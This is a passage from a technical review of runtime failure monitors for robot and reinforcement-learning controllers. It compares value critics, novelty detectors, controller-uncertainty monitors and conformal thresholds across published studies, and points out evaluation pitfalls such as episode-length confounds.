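The failures in the LIBERO test came from changed movements in mostly familiar scenes. Fei and colleagues studied what happens to an ordinary critic when the scene changes. They used Flow-SDE, a method that uses a critic to train VLAs, and measured the controller's success in familiar and unfamiliar scenes during training. Success in unfamiliar scenes improved at first but later dropped, which suggested overfitting.

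To test whether the critic was responsible, the researchers replaced its output with zero for every observation. The temporal-difference error then equals the reward, so the algorithm evaluates each action only by the rewards that follow. Among controllers with similar success in familiar scenes, those trained with the zero critic did better in unfamiliar scenes than those trained with the real critic.

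Fei and colleagues conclude that the overfitting may be linked to the critic. Their experiment is only indirect evidence about using the critic as an alarm, because the critic was still learning and they measured the controller's success, not the critic's scores for failed attempts. A critic that makes training worse can still score failures lower than successes.

A more direct test mapped the critic's output across 1,000 positions within the robot's reach. Critics trained in one set of scenes, for example LIBERO-Object, were tested in another, for example LIBERO-Goal. In the new scenes, the ordinary critic's values differed less clearly between positions, and a few were extremely high or low. The World Critic Model preserved more of the differences and produced fewer extreme values.

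Both faults would make an alarm based on the critic's score less reliable. If good and bad positions have nearly the same value, the score cannot fall much when the arm goes off course. An isolated extreme value could cause a false alarm or hide a failure. The maps show the values of positions, not which attempts succeeded, so we cannot tell from them how often either problem would occur.

Liu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a fixed critic loses in situations it wasn't trained on. Their robot had to plug in a phone charger. They repeatedly returned it to one of four situations during the insertion, varied about one second of movement, and let the controller finish. Of the 270 usable attempts, 34% succeeded. They then trained critics to predict success from the change in movement and, to a lesser extent, from the robot's joint positions.

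A critic with a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.884 on the attempts it was fitted to, but only 0.694 when researchers left out one situation at a time and tested it there. A simpler linear critic, whose only information about the movement was the average change in three joints, reached 0.741 on the left-out situations. Critics that received more detailed information fitted the training attempts better than the linear one, but reached only 0.534 to 0.617 on the left-out situations. Choosing the critic that best fitted the training attempts would therefore have given worse results in new situations.

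These figures come from only three situations, because the robot's movements varied too little in the fourth to train this part of the critic. The left-out situations also involved the same robot doing the same task, so they were only mildly unfamiliar. The linear critic was still accurate enough to raise success from 55.0% to 76.7% over 60 trials when Liu and colleagues used it to adjust the controller's movements during the insertion.

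### Why some failures lower the score and others do not

Whether the critic's score falls depends partly on how suddenly the failure happens. An alarm that compares predictions one second apart can detect a failure only if the value changes within that second. In Fei and colleagues' plots, the value fell sharply when the gripper turned at random but only slightly when it drifted about. Even a sudden failure lowers the score only if it changes something that the critic has learned to connect with the return. Running past a coin takes a moment, but the CoinRun critic's output hardly depended on the coin.

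Whether the training data contained failures also matters, but not in a simple way. Du and colleagues trained their critic only on successful demonstrations, and it still detected unfamiliar mistakes. The CoinRun critic must have trained on many failed attempts, since an untrained controller often dies, but on none in which the character reached the end wall and found no coin. Cosmos Policy's official training data also contained failures. After further training in which those failures appeared more often, 78.3% of the failing LIBERO-Goal attempts still scored above 0.5, compared with 79.5% after the same amount of further training on the unmodified official data.

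A critic may score an unfamiliar failure according to the stage of a successful attempt that the failure most resembles, which would fit these results. A block that has fallen back onto the table looks like the start of a lift, when many steps remain, so a critic that predicts remaining steps can score it correctly without having seen a dropped block before. The end wall in CoinRun looks like the last moment of a successful level, so it gets a high score. A failure that resembles no stage of a successful attempt could get almost any score. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

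If that is right, the most useful training examples are those that separate the outcome from whatever usually accompanies it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the controller ran past it. Langosco and colleagues measured this effect only in the controller, but the critic would have received the same evidence that the wall and the reward can be in different places.

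Xu and colleagues tested a similar idea on Cosmos Policy. They compared two sets of 140 failures, matched by task. One set contained new failures by the robot's own controller, and the other contained altered versions of successful attempts, identical to the originals until the movements changed. Both training runs also included the same 580 altered attempts that still succeeded. The table shows the average values on LIBERO-Goal after training.

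| Further training | Failing attempts | Successful counterparts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With the controller's own failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With failed versions of successful attempts | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the controller's own failures mostly lowered the model's scores for all attempts, successful or not. Training on altered attempts lowered the scores of failures but barely changed those of successes. Part of this advantage may come from the test, which used altered attempts of the same kind. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing.

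The researchers also tried labelling every altered attempt as a failure, including those that had succeeded. The average value of successful attempts dropped to 0.147. The model gave fewer failures a high score, but the difference between failures and successes was less than half as large as with correct labels.

With more altered attempts and longer training, the share of LIBERO-Goal failures scored above 0.5 fell to 30.2%, and the AUROC rose to 0.743. However, 38.0% of successes scored 0.5 or below, up from 31.0% with the same amount of training on official data. The benefit carried over unevenly to the three task sets that had supplied no altered attempts. The AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.629 on LIBERO-Spatial and from 0.466 to 0.587 on LIBERO-Object, but on LIBERO-10 it was 0.493, still no better than guessing.

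## Does an unfamiliar observation mean a coming failure?

Researchers who monitor observations assume that unfamiliar conditions often lead to failure, but those who monitor value dispute this. In the lifting task, the controller can succeed or fail in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

| | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | An ordinary lift. Neither monitor should raise an alarm. | The block slips from a worn gripper, as it often did in training. A novelty detector tends to miss this, but a critic that learned from such slips should catch it. |
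| Unfamiliar conditions | Someone adds a red tablecloth. A novelty detector raises a false alarm, but a critic stays quiet unless it has learned to link colour with returns. | Dust on the lens makes the gripper close beside the block. A novelty detector should catch this, but the critic's score may fall, stay the same or rise. |

Novelty becomes a worse guide to failure as controllers get better at handling unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 attempts, 200 of them in unfamiliar conditions. It fails in half of those 200 and in 5% of the other 800. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 200 unfamiliar attempts and catch 100 of the 140 failures, so half of its alarms would be correct. If a better controller failed in only 10% of the unfamiliar attempts and still in 5% of the others, the same detector would catch 20 of 60 failures, and only a tenth of its alarms would be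 correct.

### A lifting arm with altered blocks

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) asked whether a novelty detector would make a learned controller safer. They trained a simulated Fetch arm to lift a box to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 normal attempts. They then ran 100 attempts under each of five changes and counted dangerous drops, in which the box fell to the floor or more than 10 cm onto the table.

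They tested three detectors of kinds described earlier: a nearest-neighbour detector, a recurrent network that predicts future states, and PEDM. They fitted these to normal attempts only, so all five changes were new to the detectors. The detectors' average AUROCs for telling altered environments from normal ones ranged from 0.89 to 0.90.

The researchers then checked whether the alarms came early enough to help. They replayed each attempt that had ended in a drop, using the same starting point, and froze the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until stopping prevented the drop. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before the last moment when stopping would have worked. The table shows the results for PEDM.

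| Change | Successes | Dangerous drops | Preventable drops | AUROC for detecting the change | Timely alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
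| Box sliding across the table | 44 | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

On average, PEDM gave a timely alarm in 65% of the cases that needed one and a false alarm in 81% of those that did not. The other two detectors did worse on both measures. The AUROC was misleading, as the sliding box shows. PEDM detected the change almost perfectly, but usually too late to prevent the drop, and it raised an alarm in every attempt that did not need one.

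The detectors look worse than guessing in these figures partly because the test was stricter for correct alarms than for false ones. An alarm had to meet a deadline to count as correct, but a false alarm counted at any point in the attempt. The threshold also allowed 1% of normal steps to set off the alarm, which adds up over a long attempt.

Haider and colleagues never let a detector stop the arm during a live run, so they did not measure safety directly. Their results suggest that PEDM would have prevented nearly all drops of the large box while interrupting few successful attempts, because the arm rarely succeeded with that box. With the heavy box, it would have prevented fewer than half of the drops and interrupted many attempts that were going well. They conclude that novelty detection is sensitive but not specific, meaning that it detects changes but does not distinguish the dangerous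 ones.

A critic might not have solved this problem. The 100 attempts with the sliding box included 44 successes and 68 drops, so at least 12 attempts included both. A critic trained only to predict success could correctly give those attempts a high value despite the drops. The algorithm that trained the controller also trained critics, but the researchers did not test them as monitors.

### Novelty and the controller's own uncertainty

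Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compared novelty detectors with monitors that use the controller's outputs. They ran SmolVLA, the small VLA mentioned earlier, on ten simulated household tasks, with and without changes to the camera angle, sensor noise, the robot's starting position, the background, the lighting and the layout of objects. It succeeded in 79% of runs without changes and 49% with them.

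The two novelty detectors, RND-OE and logpZO, scored how unusual the controller's internal features were compared with those from its training data. The other three monitors used the controller's planned movements:

- ACE samples many plans for the same observation and measures how widely they scatter. Two tight clusters, such as plans to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, count as less uncertain than a broad spread.
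- STAC compares the current plans with those made a moment earlier, over the steps that both cover.
- VFD measures how much two separately trained copies of the controller disagree.

VFD relies on the way these controllers refine random numbers into a sequence of movements. If s runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the network computes a direction of change v at each point x along the way. VFD evaluates both copies at the points the first copy passes through and adds up their differences:

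u = Σₖ [sₖ / (1 − sₖ)] Δsₖ ‖v₁(xₖ) − v₂(xₖ)‖²

Here Δsₖ is the spacing between points, and the score is an average over several random starts. The weight in square brackets is 0.25 at s = 0.2 and 4 at s = 0.8, so disagreement over a nearly finished plan counts much more. The researchers proved that, with exact directions and infinitely small steps, this sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

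None of the monitors was trained on the changed conditions. The researchers set each alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful attempts without the changes would cross it. The table also includes 152 attempts by a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. "Caught" is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and "cleared" is the share of successes that did not.

| Monitor | Shifted camera: caught | Shifted camera: cleared | All six changes: caught | All six changes: cleared | Real arm: caught | Real arm: cleared |
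|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND-OE (novelty) | 100% | 22% | 99% | 35% | 98% | 40% |
| logpZO (novelty) | 99% | 32% | 99% | 37% | 90% | 49% |
| ACE (scatter of plans) | 73% | 74% | 75% | 75% | 22% | 85% |
| STAC (change of plans) | 72% | 63% | 65% | 75% | 4% | 83% |
| VFD (disagreement) | 90% | 54% | 92% | 66% | 60% | 87% |

Since every attempt in the table took place under changed conditions, a perfect detector of change would flag them all, including the successes. RND-OE came close to this with the shifted camera. About 71% of the attempts it flagged failed, but 66% of the attempts failed overall, so flagging all of them would have been almost as accurate.

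The output-based monitors raised fewer false alarms on successful runs but missed more failures, especially on the real arm, where STAC caught almost none. VFD had the best average accuracy in simulation and on the real arm, although ACE slightly outperformed it with the shifted camera. The novelty detectors also gave earlier warnings, and both beat VFD on the real arm on a measure that rewards early alarms.

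Another experiment examined failures under the same conditions as training. A different controller had to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, and it succeeded in only 20% of attempts. RND-OE flagged 15% of the failures and 14% of the successes, so its alarms were almost no use for predicting the outcome. VFD flagged 38% of the failures and 11% of the successes.

These results support the objection that novelty and failure are different, but they depend on the thresholds. With a higher threshold, the novelty detectors might have flagged fewer successes without missing many more failures. The results also concern disagreement between controllers, not critics. Controller disagreement did worst in the video-streaming comparison, where the controllers had learned different strategies. VFD may have avoided that problem because both copies started from the same pre-trained network.

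### Monitors trained to recognise failure

A monitor can learn from examples of failure instead of measuring novelty. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tests this approach on OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion weights. Mahato and Ren covered part of each camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced successes from 57 to 17 in 100 simulated attempts. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the controller's internal activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

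In failed attempts under the same kind of occlusion, the classifier ranked the last 15 steps before failure above other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Without further training, it scored only 0.689 when the image was shifted instead. A simpler monitor, based on the average difference between failed and successful attempts, scored 0.654 on occlusion and 0.635 on shifted images. The classifier lost most of its advantage over this simpler monitor when the type of change was new.

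Even the result on occlusion may be too optimistic. The training and test attempts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the classifier could have learned details of particular attempts. It may also have recognised how far an attempt had progressed instead of signs of failure. Shifting the image leaves black areas at the edges, so the shifted images partly resembled those with the black rectangle.

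The same monitor averaged 3.32 separate warnings per attempt when the images were normal. A monitor can have a high AUROC within failed attempts and still raise many alarms during successful ones.

A third change, to the colours of the image, caused no failures in 100 attempts. However, the controller had failed 43 times with normal images, and a colour change is unlikely to have made it perfect. The result needs to be repeated before anyone uses it as evidence that an unfamiliar observation can be harmless.

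*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared novelty with learned failure prediction in two driving systems. VAD plans a car's path, and LaneSegNet maps the lanes from camera images. A plan counted as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it introduced a collision. A lane map counted as a failure if its average error exceeded half a metre. The table gives the AUROC for predicting these failures.

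| Signal | Path planning | Lane mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Best novelty score | 0.526 | 0.729 |
| Monitor trained on internal activations | 0.844 | 0.780 |
| Monitor trained on outputs | 0.900 | 0.825 |
| Monitor trained on activations and outputs | 0.890 | 0.811 |

For path planning, the output-based monitor also received the car's current motion and the driving command, such as an instruction to turn. Adding internal activations did not measurably improve either output-based monitor.

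Novelty was almost useless for predicting failures in path planning but moderately useful in lane mapping, possibly because unusual roads are harder to map, while a planner can differ from a human driver on an ordinary road just by choosing another speed. Differences along the direction of travel were much more common than sideways ones.

A learned monitor can also recognise difficult situations without being able to tell which attempts will fail. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as heading more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's direction, the driving command alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.795. Such failures were common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance.

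The training and test data came from the same collections of drives, so the study did not test how the monitors handle new kinds of change. It supports training monitors on outcomes when conditions are familiar. Mahato and Ren's results show how much accuracy such a monitor may lose in unfamiliar conditions.

### Combining the signals

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the observations look unusual (measured by RND-OE) and the planned movements are widely scattered (measured by ACE). FIPER adds up each score over a short period so that a single odd moment is less likely to set off the alarm.

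The FIPER experiments covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. They included changes, such as different block sizes and starting positions, that did not appear in the data used to fit the monitor. With the attempts sorted into the four groups from the table at the start of this section, failures in familiar conditions had a higher average novelty score than successes in unfamiliar ones.

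This is compatible with the idea that novelty detectors miss familiar failures, because this detector learned only from the controller's successful attempts. An attempt can start normally, go wrong and then produce observations unlike those in any successful attempt. Despite the difference in averages, successes and failures also overlapped a lot in novelty, and novelty alone had a balanced accuracy of only 0.67. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

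ACE alone scored 0.74 and FIPER scored 0.78. Most of the improvement came from the chair-pushing task, where FIPER scored 0.96 and each signal alone scored 0.80. On the three simulated tasks, FIPER was at most 0.01 better than ACE. The researchers chose the type of threshold and the length of the averaging period using results from these same five tasks, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

The rule for combining the signals made a large difference.

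| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | Changes during the attempt | 91% | 65% |
| Either signal high | Changes during the attempt | 100% | 5% |
| Both signals high | Constant | 59% | 87% |
| Either signal high | Constant | 93% | 43% |

The 2026 comparison suggests that requiring two signals to agree could also help with other pairs. Across the six simulated changes, RND-OE caught 99% of failures and VFD caught 92%, so both caught at least 91%. RND-OE wrongly flagged 65% of successes and VFD 34%, so both could have flagged anywhere from zero to 34% of successes, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. The researchers did not test the two together.

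FIPER's rule may suit a critic less well. With a perfect novelty detector, the two simplest rules would work like this:

| Conditions | Alarm if both agree | Alarm if either one sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Never an alarm | The critic decides |
| Unfamiliar | The critic decides | Always an alarm |

If the alarm required both signals, the critic's warnings would have no effect in familiar conditions, where they are most reliable, and would matter only in unfamiliar ones. Triggering the alarm on either signal avoids this, but the robot would then stop every time it saw the red tablecloth.

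A compromise is to require a higher value when conditions are unfamiliar. For example, the alarm could sound below 0.4 in familiar conditions and below 0.7 in unfamiliar ones. The robot would then continue despite an unfamiliar tablecloth if the critic gave a value of 0.8, but would stop for a dusty lens if the value were 0.6. The alarm would still miss a failing attempt if the critic gave it a value of 0.9, as the CoinRun critic might after the character has run past the coin.

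Another approach is to use different monitors for different kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which uses STAC to detect erratic movement and a large vision-language model to detect a lack of progress, and raises an alarm if either detects a problem. Together they detected over 97% of failures in Agia's simulated and real tasks, although STAC alone caught only 4% of failures in Römer and colleagues' real-arm test. A critic that predicts remaining time could replace the vision-language model.

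FIPER and Sentinel do not include a critic, so neither directly tests a critic combined with a novelty detector. The video-streaming study tested value disagreement and novelty detection separately. *Beyond Penalization*, the offline learning method described earlier, compares values only in familiar states, but uses the comparison to train a controller rather than to raise alarms. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) is closer to the combination because it requests human help when a state is novel or when a critic predicts a low chance of success. It was designed for robots that learn from human interventions, so it does not show how well the same rule would work with a critic frozen before conditions change.

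## Do scores and thresholds set in training hold in use?

Engineers usually choose an alarm threshold from recordings of normal operation. When conditions change, the same threshold can produce far more or far fewer alarms, even if the monitor still ranks attempts as well as before.

### How a harmless change affects the alarm

Suppose that a monitor takes the highest anomaly score in each attempt and that these scores are normally distributed. In the training kitchen, a threshold of 0.282 gives false alarms in 5% of successful lifts and catches 91% of failures. The table shows how this threshold performs in three other kitchens, where the arm succeeds as often as in the training kitchen.

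| Kitchen | Successes: average score (standard deviation) | Failures: average score (standard deviation) | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.20 (0.05) | 0.35 (0.05) | 5% | 91% |
| Dim light raises every score | 0.27 (0.05) | 0.42 (0.05) | 40% | 99.7% |
| Flickering light doubles the spread | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.35 (0.10) | 21% | 75% |
| Bright light lowers every score | 0.13 (0.05) | 0.28 (0.05) | 0.1% | 48% |

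The AUROC is still 0.98 in dim and bright light, because the scores for successes and failures shifted by the same amount. Setting a new threshold for each kitchen would fix the monitor. The operator would soon notice the false alarms in dim light, but might not notice that the monitor misses half of the failures in bright light.

The controller's actions can also change the false-alarm rate. If dim light makes the arm hesitate, each attempt lasts longer. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of 50-step attempts contain at least one, compared with about 14% of 150-step attempts. Hesitating may also take the arm into positions that were rare in training, which can raise the scores.

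Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured a large shift of this kind in simulation. They built a monitor modelled on SAFE, a failure detector that uses a VLA's internal activations, and set its threshold for 5% false alarms on validation data. On held-out tasks, the false-alarm rate averaged 26.5%. A simpler monitor, which counted how long the gripper had gone without moving more than a centimetre, had a rate of about 7% at the same target, but its test was easier because the attempts came from familiar tasks.

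Even a 7% false-alarm rate was too high for an alarm that made the robot stop and start again. In one set of tests, the controller failed in 14% of attempts. Catching a failure early saved time equivalent to about 0.09 of a reset, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, including the expected time and resets for the new attempt. The alarm would have saved more than it wasted only if fewer than about 1% of successful attempts had set it off. This calculation counts only time and resets, so more false alarms might be acceptable for a robot that could break something.

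### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a method for setting a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. An engineer collects n successful attempts that the monitor did not train on and records the highest anomaly score in each. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the engineer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

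where the brackets mean rounding up.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold using 19 successful attempts and an α of 0.05. Since 20 × 0.95 is 19, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If a twentieth attempt succeeds under the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new attempt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold.

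This argument works for any distribution of scores and any monitor, however poor. It limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures. The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 19 attempts, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the threshold's actual false-alarm rate is above 10%. Collecting more attempts makes this less likely.

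The guarantee requires the new attempt and the calibration attempts to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Changing the kitchen breaks this assumption, so a threshold with a 5% guarantee can still give 40% false alarms in dim light. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior among the reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in use. Mahato and Ren add that dependence between successive steps can invalidate it. Using one score per attempt avoids this dependence, but not the effects of a changed environment.

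SAFE's threshold varies over time, staying a fixed margin above the average score of successful attempts at each step. A shift can therefore also cause errors by changing the robot's speed. If the arm slows down, step 60 of a new attempt may correspond to step 40 of the calibration attempts, so its score would be compared with the threshold for the wrong stage of the task. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold for this reason.

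Engineers can prepare for some changes by calibrating on deliberately varied attempts. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added distracting objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, then ran the VLA again. Across four combinations of controller and setting, two simulated and two real, using the varied attempts only for calibration raised SAFE's F1 score by 0.004 to 0.040. Using them to train the monitor as well raised it by 0.014 to 0.133.

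These gains did not always make the monitor useful. On a real arm controlled by the VLA π0, the full method had an F1 score of 0.541, while labelling every attempt a failure would have scored 0.732. Rajaprakash and colleagues do not assume that their varied attempts are exchangeable with those in use, so their method does not restore the formal guarantee. Jadhav and colleagues adjusted the threshold after each success, which does not require engineers to predict the change but works only after some outcomes are known.

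### A claimed guarantee of detection

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim to guarantee the share of unfamiliar transitions that their detector catches, which goes further than a limit on false alarms. They define a transition as unfamiliar if its probability in use differs from its probability in training.

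The detector consists of five networks called conditional variational autoencoders. Given the previous state, each network compresses the next state and tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error should be small for transitions that were common in training. After training, the controller runs for M more steps in the training environment, and the detector sorts the resulting 5M errors from lowest to highest. For a chosen δ, the threshold is the error at position 5Mδ. The alarm goes off when all five networks' errors are at or above this threshold. According to Prashant and colleagues, this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

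The calibration errors cannot support this claim, because they all come from normal transitions. With δ at 0.05, about 95% of these errors exceed the threshold, so a single network would raise a false alarm on about 95% of normal steps. Requiring all five networks to agree would reduce this to about 77% if their errors were independent. Setting δ to 0.95 would lower the false-alarm rate to 5% or less, but the claimed detection rate would also fall to 5%.

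The detection guarantee does not hold in general. For a single network, it would hold if unfamiliar transitions tended to produce errors at least as large as normal ones, but the calibration does not ensure this. Requiring five networks to agree lowers the detection rate further. The calibration limits false alarms while conditions match training, but a harmless shift can push the false alarm rate above that limit. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also produces many false alarms.

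Their experiments still show that the errors contain useful information after a shift. In four simulated tasks, they altered the physics, such as gravity or mass, or disturbed the controller's actions. They compared their detector with PEDM, which measures errors in predicting the next state, and DEXTER, which detects patterns over several steps. They also tested Sedlmeier and colleagues' method with dropout, which measures the critic's uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC.

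| Task | New detector, all changes | PEDM, all changes | DEXTER, all changes | Critic uncertainty, altered physics | Critic uncertainty, rare states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 | 0.583 | 0.850 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 | 0.376 | 0.877 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 | 0.614 | 0.823 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 | 0.669 | 0.755 |

The critic's uncertainty was better at detecting states the controller rarely visited in training, which it did well, than at detecting changes in the physics, which it did poorly. This fits the earlier point that a frozen critic has no information about new physics. However, dropout was also unreliable in Sedlmeier and colleagues' tests, so an ensemble of critics might have done better. The new detector had the highest average AUROC in all four tasks, although DEXTER was better at detecting disturbed actions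 in three of them. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so these results do not test the claimed guarantee.

### Scores that drift during normal episodes

In many tests, the faulty steps always come after the normal ones, so a score that rises over time looks like successful detection. This weakness may have inflated DEXTER's results on CartPole.

A critic's value changes during an episode by design, because less of the task remains. In a normal 20-step lift with a discount of 0.99, V rises from about 0.83 to 1, so the anomaly score 1 − V falls from 0.17 to 0. Suppose a researcher wrongly labels the last 13 steps of this lift as faulty. Every "faulty" step then has a lower anomaly score than every normal one, so the AUROC is 0. A monitor that used V as the anomaly score would have an AUROC of 1, even though there was no fault to detect.

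In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues removed this effect by pairing each faulty episode with a clean one that started from the same random seed, and comparing their scores at the same step. They tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault, each starting a third of the way through a 500-step episode. With this pairing, AUROC dropped from 0.90 to 0.54 for a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, and from 0.94 to 0.87 for PEDM.

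In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained controllers in each. They set the severity of each fault before running any detector, so they could not choose levels that favoured one method. Only four kinds of fault met their requirements in all six environments: sensor noise, sensor dropouts, a sudden shift in all the readings, and a stuck motor.

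They also ran the detectors on clean episodes and labelled the last two-thirds of each as faulty. Eight of the fifteen detectors gave significantly different scores to the two parts, so they flagged a fault that did not exist. These eight included PEDM and ACTI, the study's new detector.

The table gives the average AUROC for both studies with paired episodes. A dash means that the study did not include the detector.

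| Detector | Lunar lander, nine faults | Six environments, four faults |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | – | 0.958 |
| ACTI plus distance from familiar states and actions | – | 0.957 |
| ACTI without actions | – | 0.949 |
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| Prediction error of a single model | – | 0.911 |
| DEXTER | – | 0.905 |
| DEXTER+C | – | 0.900 |
| Statistics over a window of steps | 0.839 | 0.898 |
| Disagreement between next-state models | 0.720 | 0.864 |
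| Distance from familiar states and actions | – | 0.862 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.827 |
| Accumulated deviation from the average | 0.495 | 0.740 |
| Density of similar states | 0.730 | 0.715 |
| Divergence of similar trajectories | 0.539 | 0.630 |

The algorithms that trained the controllers all produced a critic, but none of these detectors used one. The ranking therefore shows how well the alternatives work under a fair test, but not whether a critic would beat them.

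ACTI uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state and the same action. ACTI subtracts the logarithms of the probabilities they give to a transition:

iₜ = log q_forward(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_backward(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

It then compares the result with the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) from clean episodes at the same step:

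zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The anomaly score is the average of the last 20 values of z. Removing the backward model made no statistically significant difference to the AUROC and led to slightly earlier alarms, so Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward model. Averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC. Using a separate mean and standard deviation for each step added 0.009 and raised alarms about 16 steps earlier.

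Including actions also helped less in the fair test. It seemed to add 0.09 to the AUROC in an early trial with one controller and no clean pairs, but added only 0.010 with paired episodes and ten controllers.

A good ranking did not guarantee a useful threshold. In the lunar lander study, PEDM's threshold was the highest error in a set of clean recordings, and its alarm came 272 steps after the fault on average, out of a possible 334. In the later study, 5% of clean steps exceeded the threshold, and the average delay was 12.5 steps. The environments and faults also differed, but the lower threshold probably explains much of the improvement. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps on average, which makes the shorter delay less impressive.

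A monitor could also compare the critic's value with the average value at the same step of successful attempts, but a harmless change in speed would then distort the score. Using the temporal-difference error, which compares successive predictions, avoids much of this problem. If the critic is accurate, this error averages zero at every stage of the controller's ordinary attempts, even though the value rises.

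### Robot monitors and the clock

In tests of robot failure monitors, the robot often stops as soon as it succeeds, while a failing attempt continues until time runs out. Failed attempts therefore last longer and give the monitor more chances to raise an alarm.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by replacing the monitor's score with the number of steps elapsed. This clock used no sensor data, and its threshold was set from successful attempts in the same way as the monitor's. They compared it with FIPER, the monitor that combines unusual observations with scattered plans, on FIPER's five tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5. The last column includes only attempts still running after a quarter of the maximum length and counts only alarms raised by then, so the clock always scores 0.5 there.

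| Task | Clock, whole attempt | FIPER, whole attempt | FIPER, first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.726 | 0.661 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.601 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.971 | 0.712 | 0.533 |
| Folding a rope | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| Pushing a chair | 1.000 | 0.969 | too few attempts |

Over whole attempts, the clock averaged 0.81 and FIPER 0.78. FIPER's 0.97 on the chair task is therefore weak evidence that it recognised failures from the robot's behaviour. However, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms, and FIPER did clearly better on stacking and rope folding.

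The advantage available to a clock depends only on how long attempts last. If F_S(t) and F_F(t) are the shares of successes and failures that have ended by step t, the highest balanced accuracy that a clock can reach is

½(1 + maxₜ[F_S(t) − F_F(t)])

For example, if 90% of successes but only 10% of failures have ended by step 40, an alarm that flags every attempt still running then will flag 90% of failures and only 10% of successes. Li and colleagues calculated this limit for 25 published sets of robot attempts and found that it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them.

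They then tested the cause directly in 816 new simulated attempts by a VLA called GR00T N1.7. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.965 when attempts stopped at success and 0.500 when every attempt ran for the same length of time.

Sentinel, the two-part monitor that Agia describes, has the same problem. Under Sentinel's own alarm rule, the clock's balanced accuracy was between 0.89 and 1.00 on the recordings that Li and colleagues could analyse. None of Sentinel's movement-based or vision-language monitors was clearly better than the clock. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that a step counter predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000, because all 262 failures in their tests ran until the time limit. When they considered only the early part of each attempt, the AUROC of the monitor that checked for a motionless gripper dropped from 0.979 to 0.637.

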